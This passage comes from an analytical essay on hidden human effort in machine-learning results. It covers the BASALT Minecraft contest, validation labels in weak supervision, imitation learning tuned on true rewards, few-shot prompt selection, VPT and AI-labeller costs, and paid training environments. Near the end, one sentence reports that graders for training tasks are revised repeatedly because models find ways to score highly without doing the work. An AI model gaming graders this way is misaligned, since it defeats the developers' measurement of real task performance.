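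However, GoUp still fell well short of the human players, and the judges' detailed answers suggest why. In the waterfall task, its program made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but chose worse places and took worse pictures. It is much harder to script what makes a waterfall beautiful than how to pour water from a bucket, and the organisers chose the tasks with that kind of difficulty in mind.

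### Following the intent of the contest

KAIROS returned in 2022 with largely the same people but a very different entry. The team combined IQ-Learn, the algorithm Obsidian had used when it finished just behind KAIROS, with the pretrained model and a reward model trained on live human comparisons. The organisers wanted to encourage this kind of research, but the entry scored −0.36, slightly worse than the baseline.

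The competitors, the starting model and the demonstrations all changed between the two years KAIROS entered, so its two entries aren't a clean test of rules against feedback. Still, the team's experience makes the incentives fairly clear. GoUp received $7,000 for first place, while KAIROS received a $1,000 research prize, which an adviser could award for an interesting idea regardless of the entry's score. KABasalt, another team that set out to learn from human preferences, scored −0.38 and also won research prizes.

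Milani and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using KAIROS as their example. They write that teams in such competitions can usually find a way to place high without meaningfully following the intent. Strict rules, as in MineRL Diamond, reduce this but are hard to enforce. BASALT instead allowed everything and rewarded interesting research separately, and the 2021 organisers were pleased to receive barely any questions about the rules. For future contests, Milani and colleagues recommend a wider set of working examples for teams to build on.

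Better examples would make live feedback easier to try, and the difficulty of trying it is probably part of why entries that used it did badly. But better examples wouldn't change what the main score rewards, so a team that wants first place would still do well to spend its spare weeks on scripts.

### Rules for the BEDD benchmark

In 2023 the organisers turned the tasks into a benchmark that researchers can use outside the contest. Its dataset, BEDD, contains the 2022 demonstrations, the judges' answers, and recordings of 17 players: programs from 13 teams, a baseline, a program that acts at random, and two people.

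Milani and colleagues wrote BEDD's rules partly in response to earlier claims of success on the diamond task. Some researchers had given their programs the full state of the game, made the game easier, or greatly simplified the list of actions by hand. BEDD's rules let programs see only the picture and forbid changes to the game. They allow hand-simplified actions only if every method in a comparison gets them. Final results must come from human judges, who watch the programs in a fixed set of test worlds.

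The rule on actions is sensible when a researcher trains and compares two methods. Both benefit from the same domain knowledge, so that knowledge can't explain the difference between them, unless the simplification happens to suit one method better. The benchmark's main convenience is that a researcher can compare a new program with the 17 recorded players, but the rule is harder to follow in that case because a simplified list of actions can't be applied to games that have already been recorded.

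BEDD includes no limit on the hours spent on labels, scripts or tuning, and no request to report them, which is consistent with what Shah wrote in 2021. His reason was that he expected nearly all papers to use only feedback for the task at hand. But that reason had already become weaker by 2022, when the organisers gave every team a model trained on other people's play.

### The cost of human judging

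In 2022, 65 online workers also spent 273 hours judging the entries, giving 3,049 usable answers. That is about 16 hours for each of the 17 players, more than the rules allowed for live human feedback during a program's training.

Each answer took about five minutes, because workers watched two whole videos, answered at least four other questions and explained their choice in writing. At that speed, ten hours of live feedback would produce about 110 comparisons, or 28 per task. People can compare short clips much faster (the Atari study assumed 750 comparisons an hour), but a short clip rarely shows whether a house matches its village.

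The organisers spent $14,849 on this work, slightly more than the $14,000 in prizes for the top three teams. The cost was high partly because they overestimated how long an answer would take. They expected 15 minutes and offered $3.75, or $15 an hour, but workers needed only about five minutes and so earned nearly $44 an hour. At the intended wage, 273 hours would have cost about $4,100 before fees and bonuses.

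Many of the answers didn't help to separate the programs. Workers called 37% of the comparisons a draw, and 44% of those in the pen task. The figure for 2021 was 80%, though Milani and colleagues note that a different group of judges may explain some of the drop.

BEDD lets researchers reuse these answers, so a new program needs only its own comparisons with the recorded players. Those comparisons still take human time, and a researcher may need dozens of them to tell whether a small change helped. During the 2021 contest, a public leaderboard ranked teams by volunteers' votes, but it had too few votes to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different. Shah and colleagues think this lack of feedback was one reason few teams took part. A team without a reliable score has to watch videos of its own program to decide which version to keep, and none of the limits covered those hours.

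## Labels and rewards used for tuning but not counted

A BASALT team that watches videos of its own programs to decide which one to enter relies on hidden supervision, because human judgment improves its result even though no program trains on that judgment. Most researchers can instead have a computer score each version against stored labels or a reward function, which takes little effort and is easy to leave out of a paper's count of human effort.

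### How choosing between versions adds information

Suppose a method trains only on free, unreliable labels. Its accuracy depends on settings such as the size of each learning step and when training stops. Nobody knows the best settings in advance, so a team trains 20 versions with random settings. Their true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Without any correct labels, the team has to pick a version at random and can expect 70% accuracy.

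Now someone labels 100 examples correctly, and the team keeps the version that scores best on them. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect choice would give about 79%. With only 100 examples, the team will sometimes keep a version that was merely lucky. The accuracy it can expect is roughly

$$\mu + 1.87\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

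Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true accuracies, and s is the standard error of a measured accuracy, about 4.6 points with 100 examples. The result is 77%. The training data are the same as before, so the extra 7 points come from the 100 labels. Researchers could still truthfully say the method trains on no correct labels.

A second method might be steadier, with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of only 1 point.

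| Correct labels used for choosing | Sensitive method | Steady method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 75% |
| 10 | 73% | 75% |
| 100 | 77% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% |

The steady method is better for a team with ten correct labels or fewer, and the sensitive one for a team with 100. Someone who reads only the count of training labels can't tell which row applies. (The formula treats the measurement errors of the versions as independent. In practice the team scores them all on the same examples, so some of the errors cancel and the choice is a little better than shown.)

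### Weak supervision and its validation labels

*Weak supervision* means training on labels that are often wrong, such as those from Snorkel's labelling functions. Its main attraction is that it needs little labelling by hand. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim on eight English datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision. Each dataset has weak labels for training and a validation set with correct, or "clean", labels. Recent methods used the clean labels to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, and some also used them to reweight or correct the weak labels.

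Zhu and colleagues ignored the weak labels and trained a language model directly on the validation set. In almost all cases, this beat all five weak supervision methods they tested.

Some of these validation sets are large. The one for AGNews, a set of news articles, has 12,000 examples, which would take 33 hours to label at ten seconds each. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller samples. They used each sample both to choose settings for COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods, and to train a separate model directly.

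| Dataset | Classes | Weakly labelled examples | Clean validation examples | Clean examples with which direct training caught up with COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 96,000 | 12,000 | 80 |
| IMDb | 2 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 20 |
| Yelp | 2 | 30,000 | 3,800 | 20 |
| TREC | 6 | 4,965 | 500 | 60 |
| SemEval | 9 | 1,749 | 178 | 90–180 |
| ChemProt | 10 | 13,000 | 1,600 | 100–200 |
| CoNLL-03 | 4 | 14,000 | 3,200 | 50 |
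| OntoNotes | 18 | 115,000 | 5,000 | 400 |

Labeling 80 AGNews examples takes about 13 minutes. COSINE did better than direct training only when there were about five clean labels per class. Direct training used no uncounted labels for tuning, because Zhu and colleagues fixed its settings in advance and always used the last version of the model.

Without clean labels, the weak supervision methods with random settings did no better than the weak labels themselves. Choosing settings with a weakly labelled validation set didn't help either.

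Without clean labels, it can be impossible to tell reliably whether training on weak labels will help. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show this for a "student" that learns from several weak labellers. They construct two situations with the same inputs and weak labels but different correct answers. In one, a student trained on the first labeller's labels has a higher mean squared error than the labeller (4.25 against 3.25). In the other, its error is lower (8.25 against 11.25). Any rule that uses only the inputs and weak labels to decide whether training will help is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the situations. The paper's results cover only students that are linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of neural networks. For these linear students, the number of clean labels needed to weight the labellers depends on how many questions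 about the labellers remain open, not on the size of the student's model.

Clean labels can be used for training as well as tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained models on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones. After the second step, the simplest method matched or beat the sophisticated ones. With 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

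### Harder tasks and the labels behind the rules

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results but attributed them to easy tasks. On four of six older datasets, direct training needed fewer than 200 clean labels to match weak supervision. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has tasks with more classes, rarer classes or more need for expertise, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types (Banking77) and finding unfair terms in online contracts (Claude9).

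Direct training needed more than 1,000 clean labels to catch up on Banking77 and on Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories. On Claude9 it still hadn't caught up after using all 200 available labels. After the researchers improved some of the rules for ChemProt by rewriting them, the number of clean labels direct training needed to match the F-measure rose from 800 to about 1,600.

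The contrast with the earlier study is smaller when labels are counted per class. A thousand labels over 77 classes is about 13 per class, close to the 10 to 20 that Zhu and colleagues often found sufficient. The total still matters to whoever pays for labelling, but the point where two curves cross can make a small lead look large. On Amazon31 with 726 clean labels, for example, the rules added only one percentage point.

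The comparison also doesn't count the correctly labelled examples that people studied before writing the rules. There were 24 for Claude9 and about 250 for each of the other tasks below. Their labels are supervision that direct training didn't get. The last column estimates how direct training would have done with the same number of extra labels, by interpolating between the published results.

| Task | Clean labels given to both | Rules, then clean labels | Clean labels only | Clean labels only, plus as many as the rule writers had |
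|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 250 | 75.2 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| ChemProt, new rules | 200 | 68.5 | 58.5 | 69.5 |
| MASSIVE18 (requests to voice assistants) | 254 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude9 | 100 | 48.3 | 25.3 | 27.6 |

(Claude9's scores are F-measures averaged over the classes. The others are accuracies, in per cent.)

On four of the five tasks, the advantage of the rules disappears, though not at every amount of data. With 500 clean labels on Banking77, for example, the rules would keep a lead of about 2 points. A team could also use the same 250 labels twice, first to write rules and then to train. The comparison on Banking77 would then be 75.2 with rules against 57.1 without, and the rules would clearly be worth having. But rules fit the examples they were written around unusually well, so those examples would be a poor guide to when training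 should stop. Zhang and colleagues kept the two sets apart, so their results don't show how much of the lead would remain if one set were used for both.

Claude9 is the best evidence for weak supervision. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so 100 random labels include about ten examples at most from the other eight. The law graduate student who wrote the rules could draw on legal knowledge instead of waiting for examples. Rules are also worth writing when people can reuse them. Zhang and colleagues applied English rules to machine-translated requests in other languages, and direct training needed more than 1,000 clean labels to match the results in Chinese and Japanese. The 250 labels behind those rules had to be collected only once.

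So the criticism applies to the older benchmarks and to using clean labels only to choose settings. Zhang and colleagues got their best results from the version that also trains on the clean labels, as Zhu and colleagues had recommended.

Some newer papers test whether their validation labels would be more useful for training. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) uses image labels that each name a class the image does not belong to, along with 2,000 clean labels to find the mistakes. The method reaches 91.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while a network trained from scratch on the 2,000 clean labels reaches 71.52%. However, the component that provides the method's descriptions of the images had been trained on the correct labels of the training images. Mai and colleagues disclose this and repeat the test with CLIP, a pretrained model that was not trained on those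 labels. Accuracy falls to 87.91%, which is still 16 points above the network trained from scratch. That network had no pretrained component, so some of the gap probably comes from CLIP.

### Imitation learning tuned with the true reward

Imitation learning is most useful for tasks that have no reward function, but researchers usually test it on tasks that have one because they need a score. Many also use that reward to choose settings. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that this is contradictory, because anyone who had the reward could train on it directly instead of imitating.

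They trained more than 10,000 programs on nine simulated tasks, five with walking or running robots and four with a robotic hand. They used three methods. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. Adversarial imitation rewards a program for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. PWIL rewards a program for staying statistically close to the demonstrations. For each method and task, they tried 100 combinations of settings, then simulated researchers who could try only 25 of them.

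All three methods matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task when their settings were chosen using the true reward. Hussenot and colleagues attribute the clear wins over the demonstrator to this way of choosing settings, since a method that imitates a demonstrator has no reason to do better than it. All three methods did much worse on the robotic hand tasks when their settings were chosen in other ways.

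The ranking of the methods can change too. The scores below are for Ant, a four-legged robot, and are scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. The last column uses the combination of settings that earned the most reward on one of the other four walking and running tasks.

| Method | Settings chosen with Ant's reward | Settings chosen on another walking or running task |
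|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.91 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.03 | 0.12–0.41 |
| PWIL | 1.03 | 0.61–0.93 |

A researcher who tunes with Ant's reward would recommend adversarial imitation over behaviour cloning, but someone with a new robot, no reward and settings from an older project would do far better with behaviour cloning.

The amount of hidden supervision can be enormous compared with the amount people count. Choosing among 25 combinations, with 20 checks during training and 50 attempts per check, uses the reward on 25,000 attempts. A person who judged each in ten seconds would need 69 hours. A tally of the training data would show 11 demonstrations for each walking task. (People could get by with far fewer judgments, but then they would choose less reliably.)

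Hussenot and colleagues also found a workable substitute for the reward. They compared the situations a program encountered with those in the demonstrations and chose the settings that made the two most alike. When they used this comparison to choose both the method and its settings, average performance was close to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks. The comparison needs measurements such as joint positions, so a robot that has only camera images would first need a way to turn them into suitable numbers.

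Tuning with the reward is widespread. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 programs to compare over 50 design choices and ranked them all by the true reward. All ten authors also worked on the study by Hussenot and colleagues. Using the reward is a sensible way to find out which choices matter, but the results are weaker evidence of what a user could achieve without it. Advice from such comparisons may also transfer poorly, because the best way to calculate the imitation reward differed between demonstrations from people and those from a program.

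*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) still tuned this way, searching for the settings that gave each method the highest reward and keeping the best of ten checks during each training run. It reports that the methods based on behaviour cloning did about equally well with other settings, so they probably gained less from the search. *RACE* (2026) addresses one alternative, choosing between saved versions of a robot's program without running the robot.

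### Test environments that reveal the goal

A test task can also reveal what people want, even when no one tunes anything. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the attempt ends if it falls. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which the program received a reward of log 2 (about 0.69) at every step, whatever it did. It still earned about 1,000 points, a third of an expert's score.

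Although the reward did not measure hopping, the program learned to stay upright for as long as it could, because falling ends the attempt and stops the reward. Hopper's real scoring gives a point for every step the robot stays up, for at most 1,000 steps, so staying up was enough to score well. The person who wrote the rule that a fall ends the attempt had therefore already given the program part of the goal.

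On Hopper, a constant reward gets 1,000 points without any human comparisons, and the expert gets 3,000. If a method that learns from comparisons gets 1,500, the comparisons account for only 500 of the 2,000 points between the constant reward and the expert. That is a quarter of the gap, even though 1,500 is half of the expert's score.

The same effect can make one imitation method look better than another. Orsini and colleagues compared formulas for the imitation reward, including one that is always positive, which encourages long attempts, and one that is always negative, which encourages short ones. In five of their ten tasks, longer attempts go with better behaviour, and the positive formula often performed best on those tasks. Its large lead disappeared when the researchers corrected the reward to remove the incentive to prolong or shorten an attempt.

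Shah and colleagues give Atari as another example. Bad play often gets the program stuck or ends the game, so even a program that only seeks out new situations tends to score well. Similarly, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that a trivial reward was enough for good performance on many benchmarks where programs learn from recorded behaviour, which makes those benchmarks poor tests of rewards learned from people. They identified the benchmarks without this problem and proposed new ones.

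The BASALT organisers chose Minecraft partly for this reason. Players can pursue many different goals in the game, so merely surviving doesn't produce a waterfall or a house.

### Prompts chosen with extra examples

People direct a large language model with a *prompt*, the text it responds to. In *few-shot* prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples, so the model appears to learn a task from very few labels. But accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording and on which examples it contains.

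Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, noted that earlier researchers had used many additional labelled examples to choose prompts and settings. They tested two ways of making these choices using only the few labelled examples given to the model. In *cross-validation*, they held out some of the examples, tested whether the model could predict their labels from the rest, and repeated this with other examples held out. With *minimum description length*, they chose the prompt with which the model best predicted each label from the examples before it.

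On average, both selection methods did slightly better than a random choice and far worse than a choice based on the additional labels. They often picked something significantly worse than a random choice. This is unsurprising because there are so few examples. With five, a single lucky answer changes the measured accuracy by 20 points, which is more than the difference between most reasonable prompts. Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work had significantly overestimated what language models can do with a few examples.

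Researchers in some fields changed how they tuned their models after criticism of this kind. Zhu and colleagues report that later few-shot studies either skipped detailed tuning or strictly limited how many validation examples they used. In image recognition, researchers had trained on a few hundred labels while keeping thousands for validation. After a critique in 2018, some dropped the validation set and used the same settings for every dataset.

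It is hard for outsiders to check whether labels were used to tune a prompt. Zhu and colleagues cite a few-shot result of 85.9% on AGNews from four labelled examples, while COSINE needed 20 validation labels to reach 84.2%. The count of four is complete only if nobody tested drafts of the prompt on other labelled articles. Publishing the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did for their tests of GPT-4o, lets others repeat the result but doesn't show how many drafts came before it.

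Developers now also adjust the software around a model, known as a scaffold, which decides what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize reports standard and adapted setups separately, which prevents unfair comparisons of scores but doesn't measure the tuning. If a developer compares ten versions of a scaffold on tasks with known answers and keeps the best one, those answers are hidden supervision, even if the scaffold contains no facts about the tasks.

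### When uncounted tuning is harmless

Leaving tuning out of the count doesn't distort a comparison if every method gets the same amount of tuning and whoever deploys the winning method will also be able to do that tuning. Hussenot and colleagues insist on the second condition, saying that people should choose a method's settings in the same circumstances in which they will use it.

Giving every method the same access to labels or rewards for tuning is not enough if the deployer won't have them. All three imitation methods had the same access to Ant's reward, but the resulting ranking was still wrong for anyone without a reward. Even when the deployer will have the labels, the comparison also depends on how many versions of each method are tried. Suppose two teams use the sensitive method from the first example, each with 1,000 correct labels. The team that tries 100 versions can expect 82%,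 while the team that tries one can expect 70%. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) avoids this problem on some of its tasks by reporting each method's expected performance after the same number of random tries.

The dish-rack team could easily meet both conditions. If kitchen staff already mark every badly loaded rack as part of their work, they will keep doing so after the robot arrives, and the team can use the marks to tune each method it is considering. If the team has to hire someone to make the marks, that person's hours belong in the count.

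Whether tuning on uncounted labels is harmless also depends on what the comparison is used to show. On WRENCH, every weak supervision method had the same clean labels, and a company could collect such labels too, so the benchmark ranked those methods fairly when the labels were used only for tuning. The results became misleading when people took them as evidence that weak supervision saves labelling, because a company with clean labels can also train on them.

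## Human work inherited from datasets, pretrained models and AI labellers

Much of the human work behind a modern method was done by people outside the project, often years earlier. For example, the dish-rack team downloaded a model that was built on other people's demonstrations. This work is easier to overlook than the clean labels a company pays to collect for tuning.

### Three ways to charge for earlier work

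Suppose those demonstrations took 2,000 hours to record, and 50 projects use the model. The canteen team needs 20 hours of its own demonstrations with the model, or 50 hours without it.

| Charging rule | With the downloaded model | Without it | Less human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge nothing | 20 hours | 50 hours | With |
| Charge an equal share | 20 + 40 = 60 hours | 50 hours | Without |
| Charge the full cost of rebuilding | 20 + 2,000 = 2,020 hours | 50 hours | Without |

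Counting none of the 2,000 hours gives the right answer for the canteen. People have already worked those hours, so refusing the model would add 30 hours to the team's work without saving anyone any work.

Assigning each project a share of the original demonstrators' hours shows whether building the model was worthwhile. The 50 projects and the demonstrators together spent 3,000 hours, while 50 projects without the model would have spent 2,500. The model starts to save human time overall with the 67th project. But nobody knows in advance how many projects will use the model. With 1,000 projects the share falls to 2 hours, so a method's reported effort could fall every year even if the method stayed the same.

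Counting all the inherited human work estimates how much a method would need if there were no existing datasets, pretrained models or AI labellers to use. This can mean counting everything the original builders did, or only the least human work needed to build a replacement that works as well. The two totals can differ greatly.

### The hours behind VPT

VPT is the Minecraft model that every BASALT team received in 2022. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. The web has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. Contractors therefore played for 1,962 hours while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and the researchers trained a network to infer those actions from the video. Inferring an action is easier than choosing the next one, because the network can also use the frames that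 come afterwards. The network labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, and VPT learned to play by imitating the labelled videos.

The contractors earned $20 an hour. The published results used about 4,500 hours of their play, which cost about $90,000 and included recordings made only to measure how well people do. Including recordings the researchers never used, OpenAI spent about $160,000, which is pay for 8,000 hours. The researchers themselves probably worked more hours than that, since nine people worked on VPT full time for over six months, or at least 8,600 hours at 160 hours a month.

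BASALT's rules didn't count any of this human work. Milani and colleagues report that the supplied model and demonstrations didn't count towards the 30 MB limit on what teams could upload. The table shows the result of applying all three rules to an entry that used its full ten hours of live feedback. The share is for the 63 teams that took part.

| Human work | Charge nothing | Charge a share | Charge the full cost |
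|---|---|---|---|
| Live feedback | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Organisers' demonstrations (the two published counts differ) | 0 | 6 or 10 | 361 or over 600 |
| Contractors' play for labelling the videos | 0 | 31 | 1,962 |
| Researchers' time, at least | 0 | 137 | 8,600 |
| Play in the web videos | 0 | 1,111 | 70,000 |
| Total | 10 hours | about 1,300 hours | about 81,000 hours |

(The real share is smaller, because OpenAI published the model and other people use it too.)

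Leaving out the human work behind the model was fair for ranking the entries, since every team could use the same model. But the ten-hour figure would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much human help such a program needs, because it omits that work.

The web videos make up most of the full cost. People played those 70,000 hours for enjoyment, not to teach a machine, so the videos took almost no extra work. The cost of rebuilding should still include them, because a team working on a game that nobody films would have to hire players. At $20 an hour, 70,000 hours would cost $1.4 million.

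The two meanings of "full cost" can give very different figures, as the contractors' play shows. Baker and colleagues trained the labelling network on different amounts of this play and saw little improvement beyond 100 hours. They think $2,000 of recordings could have produced most of their results, compared with the roughly $40,000 spent on the network they used. Their estimate is likely but not certain to be right, since they ran the test on a small part of the video collection. Only people who come later can make this saving, because somebody had to collect the 1,962 hours to find out that 100 might be enough.

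### What AI labels cost and how good they are

Human work can also reach a method through an AI labeller, a language model that compares two answers in place of a person. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts 2026 prices at less than one cent for an AI comparison and $1 or more, sometimes over $10, for a human one. By these estimates, the ratio of human to AI prices has grown from about 11 to over 100.

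The 2023 estimate leaves out the cost of training human annotators and of setting up the AI labeller. The labeller's setup affects how well the trained model performs. In the same study, a summarisation model trained on labels from a basic prompt won only 41 to 45% of comparisons against one trained on labels from a detailed prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. A price per label doesn't include the designer's effort in writing the better prompt.

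A statistical review that shares the book's main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback in quality on tasks such as summarising and dialogue, but the book says researchers haven't fully established where AI labels do better. Adding AI labels to human ones doesn't always help. In the 2023 study, a model trained on both won slightly under half of its comparisons with one trained on human labels alone.

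A finding that the two kinds of label match in quality doesn't show which is better for the same money. The book describes human labels as noisy but not very biased. Noise averages out as labels accumulate, but an AI labeller that consistently prefers longer answers than people do will still prefer them after a million labels. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer the longer of two answers, and the true figure is about half. A human label costs $1 and an AI label one cent. With a budget of B dollars and an AI bias of b, the expected squared errors are

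$$\text{human: } \frac{0.25}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{AI: } b^2 + \frac{0.25}{100B}$$

where 0.25 is the variance of one yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split. If the AI's figure is off by 5 percentage points, the errors are equal at a budget of $99. Below that, AI labels are more accurate, and above it, human labels are. If the AI is off by only 2 points, the budgets cross at about $620. A reward model has to learn many such preferences, so the sums in a real project are much larger.

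The calculation assumes unbiased human labels, but the contractors in the Atari study favoured clips in which the program hit the ball. The calculation still fits the book's advice to try AI feedback first and expect to add human feedback as a project grows. The 2026 review also describes new work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including proofs that this can recover human preferences.

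### The people behind an AI labeller

A one-cent AI label is cheap partly because other people have already taught the model that produces it. Thousands of workers wrote example answers for ChatGPT and rated its replies, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Before the workers did this, the underlying model had learned from an enormous amount of text.

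Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what training text would cost if developers had to pay people to write it. They assume that people type 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they put the cost of the text at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training, with a ratio of 300 for GPT-4. Several recent datasets would cost more than $10 billion, enough to pay for 2.6 billion hours of typing at that wage.

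The price per word is certainly low. By this method the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, while the 15th edition cost $32 million, not counting printing. The total may still be too high, because Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the cost of an equally *useful* dataset but calculate the cost of an equally *large* one. A developer who had to pay for every word would buy less text and choose it more carefully, much as a second VPT team would probably record 100 hours instead of 1,962. The $10 billion is therefore a poor estimate of the cheapest replacement. It is better suited to estimating what developers might owe the people who wrote the text, which is the question Kandpal and Raffel care about most.

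The charging rules give very different prices for an AI label. Suppose a model was trained on $10 billion worth of text and answers a trillion requests over its life. Each request's share is one cent, which raises the price of a one-cent label to two cents, still 50 times cheaper than a $1 human label. For a model with that many uses, charging a share and charging nothing lead to the same decision. Charging the full cost adds $10 billion to the price of the first AI label, which matters only to someone who has to build the labeller.

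### Claims of learning without human data

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. DeepMind's paper was called "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" and described the program as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this and lists what the programmers built in:

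- the rules of Go and the layout of the board
- tree search, which tries out moves and replies and keeps statistics on the results
- network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board
- a procedure that exploits the symmetry of the board, on which a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original

Most of the 17 authors also knew Go well, and one was a four-time European champion.

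Marcus is right about the title, because AlphaGo Zero used domain knowledge and a good deal of designer effort, although it used no teaching effort. DeepMind's narrower claim, that the program needed no human examples, is true.

The importance of this work depends on how much of it someone has to redo for the next game. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, also played chess and shogi. For chess, the team dropped the symmetry procedure because rotating a chess position changes its meaning. Marcus takes this as more evidence of human knowledge, because a person had to make the choice. The choice also seems small, since the rules of chess are short and the tree search and pattern-recognising layers carried over. But few tasks outside games come with complete rules and a way for a computer to determine the outcome, so the dish-rack team could not have started this way.

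A later claim of this kind has much more human work behind it. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use what they describe as "zero data" to train a language model on programming puzzles that it sets for itself. The model proposes a short program and an input, a computer runs the program to get the correct output, and the model then has to work out a missing part, such as the input or the output. The model earns rewards for both solving and setting puzzles. The reward for setting a puzzle is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail.

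The description is accurate for this stage of training, apart from one trivial example program that Zhao and colleagues say the method could do without. But this stage started from Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had already trained on vast amounts of text and code. People also chose the three types of puzzle, wrote prompts for setting and solving each type, and programmed the checks that reject unsafe or unpredictable programs.

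Zhao and colleagues report that their model scored an average of 1.8 points higher across programming and mathematics tests than the best earlier model, which was trained on 57,000 examples selected by people. The two models had different starting points, whereas the table compares methods that began from the same model.

| Starting model | Before training | Best result with human-selected examples | Absolute Zero |
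|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

The selected examples did better than Absolute Zero with two of the three starting models. Absolute Zero did clearly better with the third, a version of Qwen with extra training on code. It gained 10 points with that model and 3 with Llama. The method was the same each time, so much of its gain depended on the inherited model.

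The methods within each row inherit the same human work, so it cancels out under any charging rule. Absolute Zero comes within 2 points of a method that needs 57,000 selected examples, which is a real saving. But the inherited work doesn't cancel out when someone cites the result as evidence that AI can learn to reason without people.

### Experts and hand-built training tasks

AI companies still pay for a lot of new human work. Some of it goes into reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises. One might be a copy of a spreadsheet program with hundreds of tasks, each with an automatic grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, and found that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of a complex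 product such as Slack at about $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

One estimate they quote puts the computing cost of training on a task at about $2,400. On those figures, the task itself makes up between 8% and 45% of the combined cost. The price of a task covers both writing it and revising its grader many times, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the work.

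Experts also write the standards that AI graders apply. The Chinese article describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. When a language model later grades answers against such a list for a fraction of a cent, it relies on all of that human work.

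Spending on this work is easier to find than the hours worked. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, and that it pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. That would be about $409 million. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives a top rate of $400 an hour, while the advertisement that led one writer to Mercor offered $45 an hour and up. The $409 million would pay for about 9 million hours at $45 or 1 million at $400. Other spending is just as hard to convert to hours. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate by Forbes that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms,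 without a separate figure for environments.

Outsiders can't easily find the missing information. Kandpal and Raffel write that most developers disclose only the size of their training data, not its contents. Even the people doing the work may not know whose model they are training. Mercor's managers, for example, referred to the customer only as "the client".

### When inherited work can be left out

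People usually defend leaving out earlier work on the grounds that it is already paid for and open to everyone. Most writers of web text were paid nothing, but their work is already done too. If every method in a comparison can use the same model, counting the hours behind it adds the same number to each total and doesn't change the ranking. This defence works for BASALT in 2022 and for the canteen.

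Counting inherited work as zero is misleading when access to it is unequal. Barber and Denain report that an environment sold to only one customer costs four to five times as much as one sold to several. A developer who pays that premium is buying work that competitors cannot inherit. Suppose two companies publish training methods, and the company with the better score also trained on 10,000 exclusive tasks. Leaving the tasks out of the count would credit its method with an advantage that may come entirely from them. A fair test would train both methods on the same tasks. If that is impossible, readers at least need to know what the tasks would cost to rebuild. At $200 to $2,000 each, the total would be $2 million to $20 million.

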